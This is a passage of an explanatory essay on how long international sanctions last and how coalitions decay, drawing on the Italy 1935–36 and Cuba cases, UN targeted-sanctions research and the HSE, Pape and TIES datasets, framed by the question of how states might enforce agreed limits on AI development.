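# How Long International Sanctions Hold: Theories of Durability and Coalition Decay, and What They Imply for Limits on AI Development

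## What it means for sanctions to last

Economic sanctions are restrictions that governments place on trade, finance, travel or aid to pressure another country. They are among the most common tools of foreign policy short of war. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, counted about 600 sanctions programs in force around the world in 2023, up from roughly 200 ten years earlier. Many sanctions are short-lived, but others outlive the governments that imposed them. Of the sanctions that states initiated in the 1950s, 5.4% are still in place. Political scientists have spent decades trying to explain why some sanctions last so much longer than others, and the related question of why states that impose sanctions together so often stop cooperating.

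The same questions matter for proposals that states agree to limit the building of more capable AI systems, for example by capping training compute (the computing power used to train a model) or requiring a pause. States that agreed on such limits would need a way to penalize a government that broke them, possibly for many years, and they would probably try sanctions first.

### Senders, targets and coalitions

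A sender is a state or organization that threatens or imposes sanctions, and the target is the state against which it does so. Researchers differ on how much the sender's purpose matters. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, count a restriction as a sanction only if the sender wants the target to change its behavior, so a tariff that merely protects domestic steelmakers does not qualify. Felbermayr and colleagues use a looser definition, under which sanctions are measures that restrict economic activity between sender and target, and they record the declared objective separately. (Senders may also want to weaken an opponent or make a public stand, whatever the target does.)

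Sanctions tools include tariffs, export controls, import bans, asset freezes, travel bans, cuts in aid and blockades. An embargo, meaning a ban on most or all trade, is one of the more severe. Complete trade bans have become very rare, and about 80% of the sanctions relationships in force in 2023 did not restrict trade at all.

In many cases, the sender threatens sanctions before imposing them. It declares that sanctions are possible and identifies the behavior it objects to, whether through an official's statement, a bill in the legislature or a law that sets penalties in advance. Imposition occurs when the restrictions take effect. Of the 1,412 cases that Morgan and colleagues collected, senders imposed sanctions in 845 and went no further than a threat in the other 567. Any measure of duration has to account for the threat stage, because a dispute can run for months before a sender restricts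 anything.

Sanctions are unilateral when one sender acts alone and multilateral when several act together. In a multilateral effort, the primary sender is the state that starts it and recruits others, and the states that join are secondary senders. The United States was the primary sender in just over 48% of the cases that Morgan and colleagues collected, and Canada was second with 7.9%. ("Secondary sanctions" are penalties on outsiders who do business with the target, not sanctions by secondary senders.) Some coalitions have institutional support, meaning a mandate or official endorsement from an international organization such as the United Nations. Coalitions without it are called ad hoc. The UN had only 26 sanctions cases in force in 2023, but each covered every UN member.

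### Four things that can erode

When commentators say that sanctions have held or collapsed, they may be talking about any of four things.

Sanctions consist partly of legal measures, meaning the statutes, executive orders and resolutions that forbid particular transactions. These end when a government repeals them or lets them expire. They can also weaken while still in force, as officials add exemptions and licenses.

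Sanctions can also last in the sense that the coalition keeps its members. Political scientists call it backsliding when a secondary sender's government openly reverses its decision to take part. The remaining senders may carry on without that government. A unilateral sanction has no coalition, although foreign governments can still help or hinder it.

Enforcement effort is harder to observe. Enforcing a ban requires customs officers, bank examiners, prosecutors and sometimes naval patrols, all of which take money and attention. A government that has tired of a policy can avoid the embarrassment of a public reversal by keeping the law in place but no longer looking for violations. Firms that trade around the sanctions for profit, a practice called sanctions busting, soon notice when this happens.

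The last element is the economic effect on the target, meaning the trade and income it loses because of the sanctions. This effect can shrink even if every sender keeps its laws and enforces them strictly, since the target may find other suppliers and customers. Felbermayr and colleagues report that the effect on trade also varies strongly, even across countries within the same political coalition.

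The four influence one another. Lax enforcement weakens the economic effect, and a weak effect gives members a reason to leave. But they do not all weaken together, and two well-known cases failed in very different respects.

### Italy, 1935–36

On 3 October 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia. Both countries belonged to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. Four days later a committee of Britain, Chile, Denmark, France, Portugal and Romania reported that the Italian government had gone to war in breach of the Covenant, the League's founding treaty. EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* begins its account of the League's response with this report.

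Article 16 of the Covenant treated such a war as an act of war against all other members, who undertook to impose economic sanctions immediately. For military action, it required the League's Council only to make recommendations. E-International Relations' *The Manchurian and Abyssinian Crises and the Failure of Collective Security* traces the League's indecision over Italy to this text. Its drafters had tried to reconcile internationalist ideals with each state's freedom of action, but the result bound members weakly.

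Some fifty states still took part. From 18 November 1935 they banned loans to Italy, imports from Italy and certain exports to it. The United States and Germany were outside the League, but the coalition was extremely broad by the standards of the time. It was backed by a treaty and was responding to a clear violation.

The League of Nations' sanctions against Italy were weak because of what they left out. RevisionDojo, a study site, notes in its chronology that the export ban did not cover oil, coal or steel. The Suez Canal, the short sea route from Italy to East Africa, also stayed open. The sanctions reduced Italy's export earnings but did not deprive its army of fuel. History Learning's *Abyssinia 1935* recounts that Italian forces took Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, in May 1936 and that the king of Italy replaced Emperor Haile Selassie. The League's members lifted the sanctions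 in July, about eight months after the main measures had begun.

This was sender capitulation, an ending in which the senders lift sanctions without having their demand met. The coalition was still large when it gave up, and its members mostly dropped the legal measures together, rather than one at a time, once the war they had meant to stop was over. Judged only by the number of participating states, the sanctions would have looked strong in the winter of 1935, but their economic effect fell short from the first day.

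### Cuba, since 1960

The American embargo on Cuba began in stages. In 1960 Fidel Castro's revolutionary government nationalized foreign assets and made trade deals with the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower responded by sharply cutting the import quota for Cuban sugar, freezing Cuban assets and banning nearly all trade. *U.S.-Cuba Relations* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) dates the full embargo to 7 February 1962, under President Kennedy. Counted from either 1960 or 1962, the embargo has lasted more than sixty years.

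Other states joined the US embargo on Cuba for part of that time. In 1964 the Organization of American States, the regional body of the Americas, required its members to cut trade with Cuba, and in 1975 it let them decide for themselves. The US embargo continued, essentially unilaterally. The UN General Assembly has called for its end almost every year since 1992. In 2018, 189 states voted for the resolution and only the United States and Israel voted against it, according to UN News' *UN General Assembly renews long-standing call for end to US embargo* (2018).

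That isolation has recently eased. The 2025 resolution passed by 165 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, a shift that Mishra (2025) called noticeable in *Amid shifting alliances, General Assembly demands end to US embargo on Cuba*. On 28 October 2026 the count was 130 to 17 with 25 abstentions (Xinhua, *UN votes overwhelmingly against U.S. embargo on Cuba*, 2026), the lowest support in 30 years (Euronews, *Support for UN vote to end US embargo on Cuba falls*, 2026). The shift may be partly due to issues other than the embargo. In a debate earlier in 2026, the European Union criticized Cuba's position on Russia's war in Ukraine, and Russia alleged that foreign governments had been pressured not to support Havana (United Nations, *General Assembly Resumes Debate on Ending Cuban Embargo*). These votes measure approval of the embargo rather than membership in a sanctions coalition. A government that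 abstains does not stop its firms from trading with Cuba, so the United States faces less diplomatic opposition but has not necessarily gained a single secondary sender.

The legal measures are firmly in place. The embargo rests partly on the Trading With the Enemy Act, whose powers over Cuba the president must extend each year. On 20 August 2026, President Trump extended them to 14 September 2027 (Colon, 2026, *Trump Extends Key Sanction Authority on Cuba for Another Year*). The rules have changed more than their long life suggests. President Obama's administration thawed relations and later administrations renewed many of the restrictions, while American officials point to exemptions for food and medicine. But sanctions are increasing in 2026. On 5 November the US Treasury added two Cubans, six companies and two ships to its lists and exposed four sectors of the Cuban economy to sanctions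 risk (The Rio Times, 2026, *US Sanctions Cuban Oil Shippers, Two Ships*).

Enforcement has intensified too. In late January 2026 President Trump imposed an oil embargo on Cuba, and his administration authorized tariffs on goods from countries that supply it with oil. In October CBS News' *U.S. intercepts $3 million worth of fuel shipments to Cuba* reported that the U.S. had intercepted 90 shipments of biodiesel. Associated Press' *Cuba says US sanctions blocking its efforts to open economy* (2026) reports that the State Department has promised new sanctions every couple of weeks to close what it calls "escape valves".

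The embargo's economic effect on Cuba has changed independently of its legal force. Soviet trade cushioned Cuba for three decades, and Venezuela later became its main source of oil. When the Reagan administration designated Cuba a state sponsor of terrorism in 1982, existing sanctions were already so heavy that the Council on Foreign Relations describes the step as largely symbolic. The pressure rose sharply in early 2026, in the embargo's seventh decade. An American military operation removed Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, the oil restrictions followed within weeks, and Cuba suffered three nationwide blackouts in March alone. Tariff threats can also extend the pressure well beyond the coalition, because they give governments that have never joined the embargo, and that vote against it every year, a reason to stop selling oil to Cuba.

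The share of Cuba's hardship caused by sanctions is disputed. Cuba's foreign minister told the General Assembly that the embargo had cost the country $8 billion between March 2025 and February 2026. The European Union acknowledged the harm but said that the embargo was not the only cause, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s ‘Maximum Pressure’ Campaign on Cuba, Explained* also points to long underinvestment in the energy system. Of the four things that can erode, the economic effect matters most to the target and is the hardest for outsiders to isolate.

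### Durability and success

None of this has won the United States its main demand, a change of government in Cuba. The Helms-Burton Act of 1996 bars the president from lifting the embargo until Cuba has a "transition" or "democratically elected" government. Cuba has had the same one-party system since 1959, and in March 2026 its deputy foreign minister ruled out regime change absolutely.

In June 2026 Cuba approved 176 economic measures that give private firms more room and allow private banks, the largest economic change since the revolution. Some of them match American demands (Rodríguez 2026, *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill*). Cuba's foreign minister insisted that the reforms were a sovereign matter and had played no part in the talks, and the United States responded to them with more sanctions. Whether to credit the embargo with a partial success is therefore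 a judgment call, and anyone who scores sanctions has to make many like it. There has been no movement so far on the political demand.

Durability and success are different outcomes, and either can occur without the other. Morgan and colleagues count an imposed sanction as ended when the target changes its behavior to the sender's satisfaction (target compliance) or when the sender removes the measures. If the target yields in the first month, the sanction is a complete success but counts as very short. The League's sanctions on Italy were also short, but they failed. Sanctions on South Africa lasted from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s and ended as apartheid did, though historians still argue over how much they contributed to its end.

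Heavy economic damage does not guarantee that the target will give in, either. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, economists tended to argue that sanctions would hurt enough to make Saddam Hussein withdraw within a year, but many political scientists doubted it. By the time Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, as Felbermayr and colleagues recall, almost all scholars expected sanctions to do serious economic harm but not to make Russia withdraw. Most still wanted governments to impose and maintain them.

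Long life can be a bad sign for a sanction. Success ends a sanction, so those still in force after decades are disproportionately ones that have not worked. Early researchers studied prominent cases, which Morgan and colleagues point out had become prominent by dragging on without result. This led the field to conclude that sanctions do not work at all. Average durations can mislead in the opposite direction, by making sanctions seem shorter-lived than they are. Among the cases in Morgan and colleagues' data with a known end date, the mean duration is only 2.43 years, but that figure leaves out every sanction still in force when the data stopped in 2005, including the Cuban embargo, which was already more than forty years old.

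## Three aims of sanctions: coercing, constraining and signaling

A sanction that lasts for decades without winning a concession has failed if the sender wanted one, but some sanctions have other aims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council kept an asset freeze, an arms embargo and a travel ban on Al-Qaida, yet its resolutions made no specific demands of the group's leaders. Biersteker explained in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (2015) that the Council sometimes does not ask for a change of course because it thinks one is so unlikely. In this case, the Council wanted to make it harder for Al-Qaida to move money, buy weapons and travel, and sanctions with that aim have to last.

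The political scientist Francesco Giumelli built a typology on such differences in *Coercing, Constraining, Signalling* (2011), a study of UN and European Union sanctions. Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho adapted it for *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012), the first report of the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a large group of scholars and officials that studied the UN's post-Cold War sanctions.

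To coerce a target, the sender makes a demand and tries to make refusal worse for the target than compliance. To constrain it, the sender withholds the money, weapons, materials or expertise that a forbidden activity requires, which makes the activity slower or more expensive whatever the target decides. To signal, the sender declares that the target has broken a norm, or shows that it will accept losses over the matter. The audience may include the target, its neighbors, governments tempted to do the same thing, and voters at home.

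Most public debate covers only coercion, and often a crude version of it. Writing about Rhodesia in 1967, Galtung described a "naive theory" in which economic pain turns more or less automatically into political pressure on leaders, who then give way. Constraint does not depend on this sequence, since a rebel army that cannot buy ammunition is weaker even if its commander refuses to give way.

### One UN case of each

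Libya is a case of coercion. The Council imposed sanctions in 1992 to press Libya to hand over two suspects in the bombing of Pan Am flight 103. In April 1999 Libya delivered them to a special Scottish court in the Netherlands, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The Council ended them in September 2003, after Libya had provided compensation and renounced terrorism. The Consortium scored the case 4 out of 5 for coercion because Libya met the demands, but not on the exact terms of the original resolutions.

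In Liberia the Council wanted, among other things, to stop President Charles Taylor from supporting armed groups in neighboring countries. In May 2003 it added a ban on timber exports to its arms embargo, diamond ban and travel bans. Taylor complained that the timber sanctions had starved Liberia of revenue and that the country could not export even a toothpick. He went into exile that August. The Consortium gave this episode the top score for constraint, but Taylor also faced other constraints. Rebels had come within 10 km of the capital in March, and a war crimes court had indicted him in June.

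Angola is the signaling case. UNITA, a rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi, returned to full-scale war, and UN aircraft were shot down over territory it held. In January 1999 the Council responded with a resolution that isolated Savimbi personally. The Canadian ambassador Robert Fowler then took over the Council's Angola sanctions committee and set up expert panels, which publicly named neighboring heads of state who were undermining the sanctions. The list of banned goods stayed much the same, but the UN had become far more willing to name violators. The Consortium gave the episode 5 out of 5 for signaling.

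### Scoring 63 episodes

A sanctions regime, meaning the full set of measures on one country or group, can change so much that a single grade for it is meaningless. The UN has had sanctions on Somalia since January 1992, but by 2012 the purpose was different and the original targets no longer mattered. The Consortium therefore split each regime into episodes, periods in which the purposes, targets and context stayed roughly stable. The Angolan sanctions of 1993 to 2002 became four episodes, the shortest lasting seven months. The finished database has 63 episodes from 23 regimes, which the Geneva Graduate Institute describes as every UN targeted sanction imposed between 1991 and 2014. ("Targeted" sanctions fall on particular people, organizations, goods or sectors instead of a whole economy.)

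Researchers scored each episode separately for each aim on a five-point scale. An episode scored 4 for coercion if the target met most of the Council's objectives. A 4 for constraint required only that the target's costs had risen and that it had either made minor changes of strategy or shown signs of financial or material difficulty. An episode scored 4 for signaling if a norm was stated and the target was strongly stigmatized. The researchers then judged how far UN sanctions had contributed to the outcome, from 0 (they strengthened the target) to 5 (they were the most important single factor). They counted an episode as effective if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3, the score for sanctions that reinforced other measures.

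Biersteker reports these results:

| Rating | Coercing | Constraining | Signaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| Mixed | 10% | 17% | 30% |
| Ineffective | 80% | 56% | 43% |

The percentages are based on small numbers: 5 effective attempts to coerce, 16 to constrain and 17 to signal. (Elsewhere in the same paper, the signaling rate is 25.4%, a difference of one episode.) Overall, 38 of 175 attempts succeeded, or about 22%. Biersteker warns that this average makes sanctions look more effective than they are, because it weights the three aims equally even though some are harder to achieve than others.

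That warning also applies to comparisons between the aims. Constraint may count as effective even if the target carries on fighting, as long as it has to pay more for its weapons or change its smuggling routes. Coercion counts as effective only if it produces most of what the Council asked for. This difference in standards probably explains part of the gap between 10% for coercion and 27% for constraint. These figures also don't isolate the effect of sanctions, since diplomacy accompanied 97% of episodes and military force 55%.

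The scores also changed considerably during the project. The preliminary report of 2012 covered 56 episodes and gave rates of 13% for coercing, 42% for constraining and 43% for signaling. The number of effective constraining episodes later fell from 22 to 16, and of signaling episodes from 24 to 17, even though the database had grown. Adding cases cannot lower these counts, so the researchers must have rescored or redefined some of the old ones. The Consortium had acknowledged that such a database contains thousands of "semi-subjective judgments". The ranking is more reliable than the rates, since coercion came last by a wide margin both times.

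Results also varied by subject. Sanctions meant to constrain terrorism were effective in two-thirds of episodes. UN sanctions were not effective for any aim in the seven episodes about nuclear proliferation, all of which concerned Iran or North Korea. But the latest episode for each country was still running when the researchers scored it, and the scores cover only UN measures, which were much narrower than the American and European sanctions on Iran. Biersteker notes that the promise of suspending sanctions was widely credited with helping the Iranian nuclear talks of 2013 and 2014.

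The database is also limited to UN sanctions. Biersteker, Eckert and colleagues point out in *UN targeted sanctions datasets (1991–2013)* (2018) that these bind every member state. Their success rates may not carry over to ad hoc coalitions or to one government acting alone.

### How long each aim requires

A sanction meant to coerce should end when the target complies, so for this aim a long life is a bad sign. Drawing on an older database of nearly 200 cases, Biersteker and van Bergeijk, in *How and when do sanctions work?* (2015), report that about 40% of successes in changing behavior came in the first year, while about 60% of failures lasted more than three years. Some of this pattern arises simply because sanctions end when they succeed. They also offer a causal explanation, that the target moves workers and capital into other sectors and suffers less over time. The percentages cannot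 show how much each explanation contributes.

Even a coercing sanction that ends within weeks depends on the target expecting it to last. A government that sees the senders quarreling will be tempted to wait. Libya went further and rallied African and Arab states against the UN measures. Biersteker and van Bergeijk advise against imposing sanctions if the senders cannot sustain them or the coalition is unstable. The target must also believe that the sanctions will stop if it gives in, because otherwise it has nothing to gain by doing so. This is a problem for comprehensive embargoes, which Biersteker describes as hard to relax gradually because any easing looks like weakness. Targeted measures are easier to tighten and loosen in steps.

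Constraint has to last as long as the target's capability matters. In Angola, that was until 2002. Savimbi died in a government offensive in February, UNITA dismantled its armed wing in August, and the Council lifted the sanctions in December. The Consortium rated the last Angolan episode ineffective at coercing but effective at constraining, which fits a rebel leader who never accepted the Council's terms but had less and less to fight with. The sanctions on Al-Qaida had no such end point. One episode lasted almost ten years, during which the group could hardly move money across borders through the formal banking system, and the constraint was still effective when researchers reviewed it in 2014.

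Enforcement therefore matters more for constraint than the legal text does. If a single neighbor lets weapons through, the target may get everything it needs despite the other senders' efforts. CoCom, the Western arrangement that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, faced this problem for decades. Some constraints, though, need only be temporary. The Consortium counts slowing the target down and buying time for negotiations as constraint, and a two-year delay may be all the senders need.

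Sanctions can send most of their signal on the first day. The signal's credibility comes from what the sender gives up, as David Baldwin argued in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* (1999). When President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980 over the invasion of Afghanistan, American losses made his protest more believable than a diplomatic note. The embargo conveyed most of that message before anyone could know how long it would last. In the Consortium's preliminary data, effective signaling tended to go with unanimous Council votes, few reservations from the permanent members and immediate effect, which are all features of a sanction's first days.

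Sanctions can also become less effective as signals. The Al-Qaida sanctions signaled effectively from 2001 to 2011 but not afterward, although they continued to constrain. Lifting a sanction sends a message too, perhaps one the sender does not intend. A government that imposed sanctions to condemn an invasion may be unable to lift them during the occupation without seeming to have changed its mind, so they can last for years after it has made its point.

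### Mixed, shifting and relabeled aims

Sanctions seldom have a single aim. Most UN measures combine all three, though Biersteker finds from the wording of the resolutions that coercion is the primary purpose nearly 60% of the time. Constraint can also help to coerce. A diamond embargo that keeps a rebel group short of weapons may also persuade its leaders that they will do better by negotiating. In Sierra Leone in 2000, diamond sanctions reportedly helped to bring the Revolutionary United Front, the main rebel group, to an unconditional ceasefire. Whether that counts as constraint or coercion is partly a matter of judgment.

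There may also be more than these three aims. Nossal (1989) treated sanctions as punishment, which need not change the target's behavior, weaken the target or send anyone a signal. It is hard to say when such a sanction should end, except when the senders feel the target has suffered enough.

A more serious problem is that senders can rewrite their aims after the fact. A government that has failed to win a concession can say it only meant to weaken the target or make a stand, and almost any sanction harms its target somewhat. Baldwin thinks politicians have good reason to do this, or to announce modest goals in advance. When President Clinton threatened to attack Iraq in February 1998, he described aims that he could easily declare achieved, though most observers understood that he wanted more. Baldwin says scholars must judge a policy by its real goals and should acknowledge when it only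 partly achieves them.

The Consortium's method gives some protection against aims being revised in hindsight, because it takes them from Security Council resolutions and not from what officials say years later. In the two Al-Qaida episodes before September 2001, when the sanctions also targeted the Taliban, the Consortium rated coercion ineffective. Afterwards it marked coercion "not applicable" and rated constraint effective. The Council's resolutions did stop making specific demands of Al-Qaida's leaders, at a time when the threat had changed greatly, so there is contemporary evidence of a real shift in aims, even though the new rating looks suspiciously like a way to drop a failed demand.

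Resolutions are still imperfect evidence of a coalition's aims, because diplomats bargain over the wording and sometimes leave it vague so that everyone can sign. Members may want different things from the same text, which makes Baldwin's "real goals" hard to identify. The terms for lifting a sanction can help identify them. Senders are at least partly trying to coerce if they have named specific acts that would end the sanction and would honor the offer. If they would keep it whatever the target promised, they are probably trying to constrain or punish the target.

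### Success compared with what?

Giumelli has argued that sanctions should count as successful only after a realistic assessment of whether they met their expected results. Baldwin goes further and separates the question of whether sanctions work from the question of whether a government should use them. Knowing the success rate settles only the first, because sanctions with a 10% chance of success are still the best choice if every alternative is worse.

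The comparison also depends on each option's drawbacks. Baldwin points out that the United States could have driven Iraq out of Kuwait with nuclear weapons in August 1990, but the consequences ruled that out. Sanctions were available on the day of the invasion. They did not make Saddam Hussein withdraw, but they imposed heavy losses on Iraq and gave the United States time to assemble forces and a coalition. Baldwin considers it misleading to say that sanctions failed in the Gulf and force succeeded, because both contributed.

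Baldwin proposes five dimensions of success: how effective the sanctions are, what they cost the sender, what they cost a target that refuses to comply, how much the sender has at stake, and how much the target has at stake, which determines how hard the task is. Robert Pape, a political scientist skeptical of sanctions, disputed the third, replying that a target's suffering does not turn failure into success. Baldwin answers with an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose someone buys a bullet and his enemy buys a bulletproof vest. The bullet was a waste if the vest was cheap, and an excellent investment if the vest was expensive.

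Pape's point holds for a sender that wants only compliance, because the target's losses matter to it only as a way of getting compliance. But if the sender also wants a rival to have less to spend on its army, which is close to what the Consortium calls constraint, the losses are useful even if the rival doesn't comply. Baldwin's approach is the better guide to choosing a policy, but it is much harder to apply. Foreign policy has no common unit, like money, for adding up the five dimensions, and nobody observes what the rejected alternative would have done. Baldwin also thinks the study of military force is no further along than the study of sanctions. In the estimates he cites, starting a war succeeds between 40% and 72% of the time, compared with 35% for sanctions in a leading study, but research on war often leaves out its costs.

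By the same reasoning, a government deciding whether to keep a sanction should compare keeping it with lifting it now, not with the world before the dispute. If Britain had not imposed sanctions on Rhodesia, other states would have concluded that it approved of the white-minority government there, and lifting the sanctions early would have suggested the same. A government can therefore have good reasons to keep a sanction that it no longer expects to coerce anyone. It should then weigh the losses and harm the sanction continues to cause, including unintended harm. Biersteker reports more corruption and crime in 69% of UN episodes, stronger authoritarian rule in the target in 54%, and damage to the Security Council's legitimacy and authority in 39%.

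## How sanctions datasets code success, duration and participation

Estimates of how often sanctions succeed range from under 5% to 56%. Much of the spread comes from the coding rules researchers use to decide which disputes count as sanctions, how each one turned out, and when it began and ended. The dataset that Biersteker and colleagues describe covers 63 UN episodes. The more widely used datasets also cover sanctions by single governments and ad hoc coalitions.

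### The Hufbauer–Schott–Elliott data

Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott began collecting historical sanctions cases in 1982, with help from Kimberly Ann Elliott. Their dataset, usually called HSE, became the main evidence on whether sanctions work. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer et al. 2007) has 174 case studies, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador after a coup in 2000. Some cases have several targets, goals or phases, so the studies yield 204 observations.

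The dataset includes a case only if a government withdrew customary trade or financial relations, or threatened to, in pursuit of a foreign policy goal. This excludes ordinary commercial disputes and most controls on arms exports. The dataset includes CoCom because the United States and some of its allies wanted to damage the Soviet bloc's economies as well as deny the bloc weapons. The researchers worked mainly from English-language sources and acknowledge that they probably missed many sanctions between smaller powers, along with threats that governments made in private. Only 11 of the 204 observations are threats that the sender never carried out.

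Each observation gets two scores from 1 to 4. The policy result score measures how far the sender got what it wanted:

1. The attempt failed.
2. The outcome was unclear but possibly positive.
3. The sender partly achieved its goals.
4. The sender largely or entirely achieved them.

The sanctions contribution score measures how much the sanctions had to do with it:

1. They made matters worse.
2. They contributed little or nothing.
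3. They made a substantial contribution.
4. They were decisive.

The researchers multiply the two scores and count a product of 9 or more as a success. Because each score is a whole number from 1 to 4, both must be at least 3 for the product to reach 9. A partly achieved goal to which sanctions contributed substantially therefore counts as a success (3 × 3 = 9), but a fully achieved goal to which they contributed little counts as a failure (4 × 2 = 8).

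By this standard, 70 of the 204 observations are successes, or 34%. The rate is 51% for modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, and between 21% and 31% for more ambitious ones. On the policy result score alone, 54% would count as successes. The difference is about a fifth of all observations, in which senders achieved at least part of their goal but the researchers attributed this mainly to something else, often military force.

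Hufbauer and colleagues concede that the scoring involves "a good deal of subjective evaluation". They tried to limit their own bias by relying on earlier scholars' verdicts, which works best when at least two people have studied the case. Dashti-Gibson, Davis and Radcliff pointed out in 1997 that the contribution score also creates a statistical problem. If coders already believed that close trade ties make sanctions more effective, and therefore gave higher contribution scores where ties were close, a study of whether trade ties matter will partly measure the coders' beliefs. Many later researchers have therefore used only the policy result score, which means they also count successes that sanctions did not bring about.

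HSE measures duration coarsely, by subtracting the starting year from the final year and ignoring the months, with a minimum of one year. It records an episode that ran from January 1981 to November 1983 as two years, although the episode lasted 34 months.

For participation, they grade international cooperation with the primary sender in four steps:

| Score | Cooperation | Example |
|---|---|---|
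| 1 | None | India's sanctions on Nepal, 1989–90 |
| 2 | Verbal support, perhaps token restrictions | US sanctions on the Soviet Union over Poland, 1981 |
| 3 | Meaningful but limited restrictions by some major trading partners | The early phases of US sanctions on Cuba |
| 4 | A major, coordinated effort by important trading nations | UN sanctions on Iraq |

A separate yes-or-no variable marks cases where an international organization supported the sanctions and both sender and target were members. The average cooperation score is 2.1 for both successes and failures. Senders tend to look for help when the goal is hard, so the equal averages do not show that partners are useless. Among attempts to win major policy changes, such as the surrender of territory, successes averaged 2.5 and failures 1.8.

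### Pape's recount

The best-known attack on HSE is Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). Pape re-examined the second edition, which claimed 40 successes among 115 cases, and accepted five of the 40, which lowers the success rate across all cases to just over 4%.

Pape wanted to know what sanctions can achieve without force. He counted them as successful only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions beforehand, and there was no more credible explanation for the concession. When force was also threatened or used, he looked at timing. If a target held out for years under sanctions and conceded soon after a military threat, he attributed the concession to the threat, unless the target's leaders had credibly said otherwise.

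He sorted the 35 rejected successes by type of error. Force had settled 18 of them, the target had made no meaningful concession in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge.

Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. India's army conquered the princely state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948, and HSE listed the outcome as a success for Indian sanctions. HSE also credited League of Nations sanctions with making Greece withdraw from Bulgaria in 1925, although, according to Pape, the League's Council had rejected sanctions in favor of a naval demonstration. (The third edition, ten years after Pape's article, still presents the Greek case as a success.)

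Rhodesia is a more difficult case. Britain and the UN imposed sanctions in 1965, and white-minority rule ended in 1979. Pape credits the guerrillas, who from the mid-1970s could operate from Mozambique with growing Soviet and Chinese aid. He says sanctions did little to the Rhodesian economy in their first ten years. But if they later left the government with less money for the war, they contributed to the outcome in HSE's sense. Pape would call that economic warfare, a separate strategy that works by weakening an opponent's army, and would not count it as a success for sanctions.

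Elliott (1998) replied for the HSE team that Pape had mistaken the study's purpose, which was to find out whether and how sanctions contributed to the outcomes senders wanted, not whether they caused them. Pape stood by his findings in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Baldwin considered whether the two sides were talking about different things.

HSE and Pape were largely measuring different things. HSE's 34% estimates how often sanctions helped, while Pape's 4% estimates how often they were enough without force. But Elliott's reply does not justify counting cases in which the target conceded nothing as successes, and HSE's wording has added to the confusion. In the second edition, a contribution score of 3 meant a "modest" contribution. The third edition's scale calls it "substantial", yet the concluding chapter says that a total of 9 means only a modest contribution to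 a partly achieved goal. Pape's method is also biased, because he rechecked the claimed successes but not the 75 failures, so his recount could only lower the success rate.

### TIES and the threat stage

HSE contains few cases that ended at the threat stage, which is a serious gap if sanctions work best as threats. Targets willing to yield may do so before the sender restricts anything, and a dataset of imposed sanctions misses those successes (a selection effect). Morgan and colleagues built the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset largely to address this problem. About 40% of its 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 never went beyond a threat. Nearly half of the cases (672) are purely about trade. HSE excludes such disputes, and Pape would too.

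TIES coders record the final outcome and whether it came at the threat stage or after imposition, but they do not score how much the sanctions contributed to it. At either stage, the target may acquiesce partly or completely, the sender may capitulate, the two may negotiate a settlement, or the dispute may end in stalemate. Coders also rate the outcome for each side from 0 to 10. They often disagreed about the exact ratings but seldom about which side had done better.

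The success rate depends heavily on which of these outcomes a researcher accepts, and on what he or she does with the 388 cases that were still running or whose outcome is unknown:

| Definition of success | All 1,412 cases | 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Target acquiesced, partly or completely | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| Target acquiesced or the sides negotiated a settlement | 40.8% | 56% |
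| Coders rated the outcome better for the sender than for the target | 32.2% | 44% |

The 56% rate uses a generous definition of success. It counts settlements, in which the sender usually made concessions too, and 45% of the successes came at the threat stage, before the sender had imposed anything. None of these rates measures whether the target gave in because of the sanctions.

TIES measures duration in days. A case begins with the first threat, or with the sanctions themselves if the sender gave no warning. A case that never gets past a threat ends when the target complies or the sender clearly decides not to act. Many threats fade away instead, so Morgan and colleagues count a case as over if they find no mention of the threat for one year after the last news report. For example, if a threat is made on 15 April 2001 and not mentioned again over the next year, the case ends on 15 April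 2002. If the sender threatens the same target again a month after that, a new case begins.

This convention affects the TIES mean duration of 2.43 years, which is too low because it leaves out sanctions still in force. The mean also includes disputes in which nobody imposed sanctions, and a threat that lapsed within a week still counts as lasting a year. The mean in HSE is 6.4 years. Morgan and colleagues attribute the difference to the threats, trade disputes and obscure cases that TIES includes. Almost half of all TIES cases end within a year and 95% within nine years, so the decades-long embargoes that dominate public debate are rare. A study of how long imposed sanctions last should exclude the threat-only cases and find a way to include sanctions that have not ended.

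Each TIES case also has exactly one target, so a policy aimed at many countries becomes many cases. After 2000, the United States threatened to sanction governments that had joined the International Criminal Court unless they exempted Americans from prosecution. This campaign accounts for 71 cases, more than a third of the non-trade cases between 2000 and 2005.

A case can have up to five senders, one of them marked as primary. A separate variable identifies any international institution involved. Coders put several senders into one case if the senders coordinated their efforts or made identical demands.

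The team had planned to cover cases through 2010 but stopped at 2005 because information on recent cases was patchy and many had not ended. The project's website still offers that version, and *Initiation of Sanctions Cases, 1945-2005 (V.4.0)*, by Morgan, Bapat and colleagues, provides a file that corrects coding errors found since that version was released.

### Newer and larger collections

The Global Sanctions Data Base extends much closer to the present. Its fourth and latest release contains 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, including the recent sanctions on Russia (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4*). The data come in two versions, one of which lists sanctions case by case. The other, which suits economists who study trade, shows year by year whether one country in each pair had sanctions on the other.

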